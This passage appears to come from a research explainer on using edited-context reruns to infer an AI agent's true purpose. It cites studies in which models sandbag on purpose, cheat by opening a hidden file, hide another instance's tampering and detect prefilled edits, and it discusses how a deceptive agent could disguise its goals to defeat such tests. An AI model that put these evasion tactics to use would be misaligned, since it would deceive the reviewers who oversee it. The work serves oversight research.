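*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. The experimenters trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer. On tests of whether the model had lied, cheated or given in to pressure, the observer scored 0.907 on the same scale. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The experimenters take this as evidence that the observer benefits from access to the model's internal processing. However, an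 outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, so the two larger models may have scored lower because the training suited them badly. The tests also mostly concerned what the model had done rather than why.

### Testing "faster tests"

In the customer table example, the reviewer can use the stated reason to predict the results before doing any reruns. The comparison table lists these predictions beside those for an agent that wanted the copy only for the report.

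| Change to the context in cycle 2 | If the copy was only for faster tests | If the copy was only for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the live database are now just as fast | The agent stops asking | It keeps asking |
| The company has cancelled the tests | It stops asking | It keeps asking and gives another reason |
| The tests use only the orders table | It asks for the orders table | It still asks for the customer table |
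| The tests take three hours instead of 50 minutes | It asks more often | Its requests hardly change |
| Another team will supply the report's data | It keeps asking | It stops asking |

Suppose the agent asks for a copy of the database in 62 of 100 reruns of the original context, but in only 8 when the context is edited so that tests on the live database are just as fast. Then speed mattered to it. If it still asks in 60, it did not need that reason, and the reviewer should read the reasons it gives in those 60 reruns. It might now write that a copy would be safer and, when another edit makes the live database equally safe, that a copy would be more convenient. An agent that keeps making the same request but changes its reason is probably not acting on any of the reasons it gives.

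But 60 requests out of 100 do not prove that "faster tests" was false, because the agent may have had two reasons, each enough to prompt the request. Suppose that deleting the report alone leaves 58 requests, and that deleting it and also making the live database fast leaves only 5. "Faster tests" was then a genuine reason, but the approver never learned that the agent would have asked for the copy even without it.

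## When does a rerun give the wrong answer?

A goal-removal rerun can fail to detect that an agent acted for the suspected goal, or can point to a goal that was not the agent's reason. Both errors can occur even when the agent is not trying to mislead the reviewer, and a deceptive agent can cause more of them.

### When another reason is enough

A reviewer can easily miss a purpose by removing it while another reason for the action remains. Suppose the prospect of faster tests is enough to make our agent ask for the copy in 80% of runs, and the report, independently, is also enough in 80%. With both in its context, the agent fails to ask only when neither is enough, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs, so it asks in 96%. When the reviewer deletes the report, the rate falls by only 16 points, to 80%, although the report alone would also have made the agent ask in 80% of runs.

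The table keeps the report at the same strength and varies the other reason. The last column uses the earlier formula for the number of reruns and is approximate.

| How often the tests are enough | Requests with both reasons | Requests without the report | Drop | Reruns per version to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% | 80 points | Fewer than 10 |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 17 |
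| 80% | 96% | 80% | 16 points | 60 |
| 95% | 99% | 95% | 4 points | 280 |

A good innocent reason for an action can hide another reason almost completely. An agent could therefore conceal its purpose by favouring steps that are easy to justify, as preparatory actions often are.

The reviewer can respond by removing reasons in combination, as the investigation of Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing required. Two reasons require four versions of the context: with both, with each alone and with neither. Seven reasons require 128 versions, or 12,800 reruns at 100 per version, so in practice the reviewer has to choose which combinations to test, and can remove only the reasons they have thought of.

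### Goals that survive deletion

A goal can also keep influencing an agent after the reviewer has deleted it, for instance through the agent's earlier work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated hedge fund for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. They then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions, left the transcript unchanged, and let the agents continue for ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet usually switched when it could reason before acting. Stakeholders also sent messages pressing for profit during those ten steps, so the transcript may not have been the only cause.

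Agents can inherit a goal from another model's transcript. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a hedge-fund run in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted under the same pressure when it ran the fund from the start. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its instructions across the hedge-fund experiments. The effect depends on the task, as it was much weaker in a simulated emergency room where agents had to rank patients.

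A reviewer who deletes the note about the report but keeps the transcript of cycle 1 may have the same problem. If the agent has already listed the columns that the report needs, it may continue from that list even though the goal is no longer stated. What the agent already has can also affect the rerun. After a temporary emissions goal ended, several models in the hedge fund put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they already held. Similarly, an agent might keep a copy that it would no longer ask for.

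A deleted goal may also persist in the model's cached state. Software usually saves the numbers, called keys and values, that a model has computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a rerun restores this cache, deleting a note from the text does not remove what the model has already computed from that note.

In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (October 2026), Gupta, Krier and Matlin edited such a cache directly. A small open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B, advised two clients with opposing goals, such as ready cash and long-term growth, in one shared conversation. In 22% of 150 decisions, it departed from the goal of the client it was serving, although it had followed that goal when the other client was absent. The researchers then zeroed the cached values in the network's middle layers for the words that stated the other client's goal. On average, this doubled the probability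 of the option that suited the current client relative to that of the option that suited the other.

As a control, they did the same to an equal number of the other client's words that did not state the goal. Judging by the differences they report, this multiplied the ratio by about 1.5. Much of the effect therefore did not depend on removing the goal statement. Perhaps any damage to the other client's text weakens its influence. Or perhaps the goal had spread to the surrounding words, because the numbers a model computes for each token also reflect the tokens before it. If so, removing only the goal's words from a cache would leave part of the goal behind.

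The intervention also changed few actual choices. Of 166 decisions that had not followed the current client's goal, 23 switched to it. A reviewer can avoid old cached state by having the model process the edited text from the beginning. But the clients' goals also interfered with each other when Gupta and colleagues had the model process the full conversation from the beginning, so this helps only if no wording of the goal remains in the text.

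Even then, the agent may infer the goal, for instance from a customer report that the company published at the same time last year. Models can also notice an edit but give other information more weight. In the maths test on which DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low, Aditya and Gerson added a sentence to say that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, down from 60.5%. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the new sentence but gave more weight to the documentation about deployment. From these rates alone, confusion about the user's wishes would seem to explain less than half of the underperformance, but the more thorough edits described earlier removed nearly all of it.

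Finally, a goal may come from the model's training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess when asked. A reviewer who searched such a model's context for its goal might find nothing to delete.

Running the same context on another model can at least show whether training matters. In one game, a model had 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time, and it could cheat by opening the file containing the number. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs, and the more capable Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6%. The task was the same, so the difference came from the models. The comparison does not show what either model had learned in training.

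### Edits that change more than the goal

An edit can also have side effects, as it did in the guessing game. To find out whether being assessed made Kimi K2 Thinking cheat, Aditya and Gerson presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But in its reasoning, the model more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to look for the file. The two effects probably worked against each other, so the 20-point drop may understate how much the assessment mattered.

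Side effects of deleting a goal can also make it seem more important than it was. If the report was the only urgent task in the agent's memory, deleting it might make the agent less active in general, so it would request fewer copies of anything. A reviewer could check this by deleting a different urgent task of similar size in the control version.

The reasons the agent gives in the edited reruns help show whether the edit worked as intended. When the investors' email was edited so that the surveillance company tracked vehicles instead of people, Kimi K2.5 no longer cited human rights in its notes about its changes, and the share of notes with any ethical reason fell from 84% to 26%. The edit had removed most, but not all, of the ethical content that Kimi responded to.

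### Models that notice edited text

An agent could notice that its text had been altered and infer that it was in a rerun, which would help it mislead the reviewer if it wanted to. Researchers have studied this awareness of edited context mainly with prefills, which are passages that someone else writes into the model's side of a conversation.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (June 2026) tested eight models on trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer, which they call resistance. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had written all of its side of the conversation.

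Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models hardly ever detected an insertion. Whether a model noticed an insertion often didn't match whether it resisted it, including for Opus 4.5.

| Place of the inserted text | Noticed it but followed it | Resisted it without noticing |
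|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier answer | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

When another model had reworded the inserted text, Claude models detected it far more often but were no more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. A model can therefore return to its usual behaviour without detecting the insertion. If a reviewer inserts old reasoning into a context that lacks the report and the reasoning has little effect, the model may have rejected it because it no longer fitted the context.

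The detection rates in more realistic tests are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which someone had written misaligned actions into its side of the conversation. But Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of Opus behaving that badly for comparison, and a model that disowned all bad behaviour would also have scored highly. On coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In another case, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue. A tool for reruns could leave similar traces.

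When Wang and colleagues had models continue an altered conversation without asking them about the change, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned it, and they rarely did. So a chain of thought that does not mention tampering is weak evidence that the model detected none.

A model can also react to text it didn't write without saying so. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this reaction using entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued other text. Differences in format or subject could explain part of this gap, but when five models processed each other's answers to the same 20 questions, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect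 grew with model size and was nearly absent in the smallest models.

Awkward wording in an edit might change the action rate by itself, because it can make the agent less certain. A less certain agent spreads its choices more widely, so it may take rare actions more often and common ones less often. The reviewer should have the same person or model write the main edit and the control edit, so that both are equally unfamiliar to the agent.

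Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, the user would ask it to think of a food, and the inserted opening would be about haggis. In the five of eight topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that its opening had been inserted. The researchers then replaced the cached state for the user's question with that of a question about the inserted topic, such as haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four of the five topics and to 16% in the other. Apparently, the model had stored an intended answer before it began to respond, and it compared the opening with that answer. A restored cache could therefore preserve a deleted goal and also help the agent detect the deletion.

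Llama 3.1 is far behind current models. Neither study tested changing an instruction or a memory note, which is the edit our reviewer would make most often. Memory notes are an intermediate case because the agent writes them but later receives them as input.

### Noticing a test and adjusting to it

Even an agent that notices something artificial may not behave differently. Aditya and Gerson distinguish "simulation awareness", in which a model recognises that its surroundings seem artificial, from "evaluation awareness", in which it works out what is being tested and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. An agent might think the company in its context looks invented without knowing whether a tester would want it to ask for the copy. To defeat a goal-removal rerun, it would also have to guess that the reviewer suspects the report, even though the reviewer has deleted the report from its context.

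Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the task with the investors' email might be a test. In one run, it added that the right response would be the same even if it were. Aditya and Gerson found nearly identical rates of whistleblowing, refusal and compliance in runs with and without such remarks. They concluded that Kimi had noticed the artificial setting but had not changed its behavior in response.

The comparison supports this conclusion only weakly, because fewer than 10% of runs mentioned a test. If it covered about as many runs as the original version of the scenario, roughly 108, then no more than 11 mentioned one, and the margin of error for the difference in whistleblowing is about 30 points. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic chose the main cases for one of its audits from transcripts without such remarks, but acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that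 this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. A reviewer could learn more by varying how much the context looks like a test, for instance by adding real customer names to some versions and obviously invented ones to others, and checking whether the action rate changes.

### An agent that asks either way

An agent could make a rerun give the wrong answer without recognising it as a rerun, if it always behaved as though it might be in one. Suppose it asks for the copy in about 90% of runs whether or not the report is in its context. A reviewer who deletes the report will see the same rate and find no sign that the report mattered. This is the hardest case for the method, but such an agent would have to meet several demanding conditions.

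For the rerun to give the wrong answer, the agent would have to request the copy to serve a goal it can't see, since in the edited rerun it has never heard of the report. Training might have made it collect data for whatever use turns up. Otherwise, it would have to reason that other runs of the same model may need the copy, and that requesting it too will help hide their reason. DeepSeek R1 showed a little of this solidarity when it hid an earlier instance's tampering, but R1 had read a note explaining what that instance wanted.

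An agent without the goal would also have to know which actions to disguise. Dozens of harmless steps could serve some goal, and the agent cannot tell which of them matter in the runs that include the goal. It would have to take all of them or follow a pattern fixed in training. Matching the rate at which the other version takes an action is easier, because a rough match is enough. With 100 reruns of each version and a rate near 90%, a difference of 8 points can still be due to chance.

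The agent's behaviour would then have to fit its stated reason under other edits. For example, if the agent says it wants a copy of the database for faster tests, the reviewer could make the live database as fast as a copy. If the agent still asks for a copy, the reviewer will look for another reason. If it stops asking, it must also stop in real cases where the tests do not need a copy, and then it has no data for the report. It could keep asking in those real cases only if it could tell them from reruns.

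An agent that never made an exception would behave exactly like one that wanted only faster tests. Faster tests would then be its purpose under the behavioural definition of intention. The remaining danger is an agent that makes exceptions in situations no reviewer has thought of, such as when the data are unusually valuable.

Acting the same way everywhere also makes the agent more likely to be investigated. Suppose, with invented figures, that it makes 100 similar decisions and has a use for the copy in 10 of them. If each request has a 2% chance of leading the approver to investigate, the chance of at least one investigation is 18% if the agent asks only when it needs the data and 87% if it asks every time.

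But preparatory actions may involve very little risk or effort. A copy that looks like routine test data might have almost no chance of arousing suspicion, and making it takes almost no effort. In the maze experiment, even an ordinary agent often picked up a useless key when doing so added no steps. A reviewer who sees the same action rate with and without a goal therefore can't tell whether the agent is disguising its purpose or acting out of habit.

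It may seem that only an investigator as capable as the agent could expose such a disguise. One reply is that a weaker investigator can still put the agent in many different situations, and that the agent has to keep up its disguise in all of them. If it gives itself away in 5% of situations, independently of each other, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 situations is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

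If an investigator runs 50 tests, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an innocent agent has a 92% chance of failing at least one. The investigator therefore has to repeat every suspicious comparison with new reruns. A real difference should appear again, but one due to chance usually won't.

This reply assumes that the investigator can think of the revealing situations and make them convincing. A much more capable agent might anticipate them or recognise them as tests, and even people who favour the approach do not expect it to work on a superintelligence. Tests have already been inconclusive on an existing model, Kimi K2 Thinking, when investigators tried to find out whether it knew that the developer would disapprove of its shortcuts. *Model Incrimination* relied on agreement between different kinds of experiment because there was no independent way to establish the model's reasons.

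### Why a drop counts for more than no drop

If deleting the report sharply reduces the agent's requests and a comparable control edit does not, the report influenced the requests but was not necessarily their purpose. If the rate stays the same, the agent may not have had that purpose, or it may have had it but kept making requests because of a second reason, a leftover plan or a trained disposition, or to disguise its purpose.

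The table shows how much each result should change a reviewer's mind, starting from a 10% probability that the copy was for the report. These figures are also invented.

| Agents with the purpose whose rate drops sharply | Other agents whose rate drops sharply | Probability of the purpose after a sharp drop | Probability after no sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 69% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 93% | 4.3% |
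| 10% | 3% | 27% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 69% | 9.1% |

The reviewer can lower the figure in the second column by using better controls and repeating the comparison. This makes a sharp drop stronger evidence, even against agents that usually hide their purpose, but it hardly changes the last column. How reassuring an unchanged rate is depends on the first column, which the agent can influence. Researchers could estimate the first column's figure by running the test on models with purposes they had planted, but the estimate would be too high for an agent that hides its purpose better than those models do.
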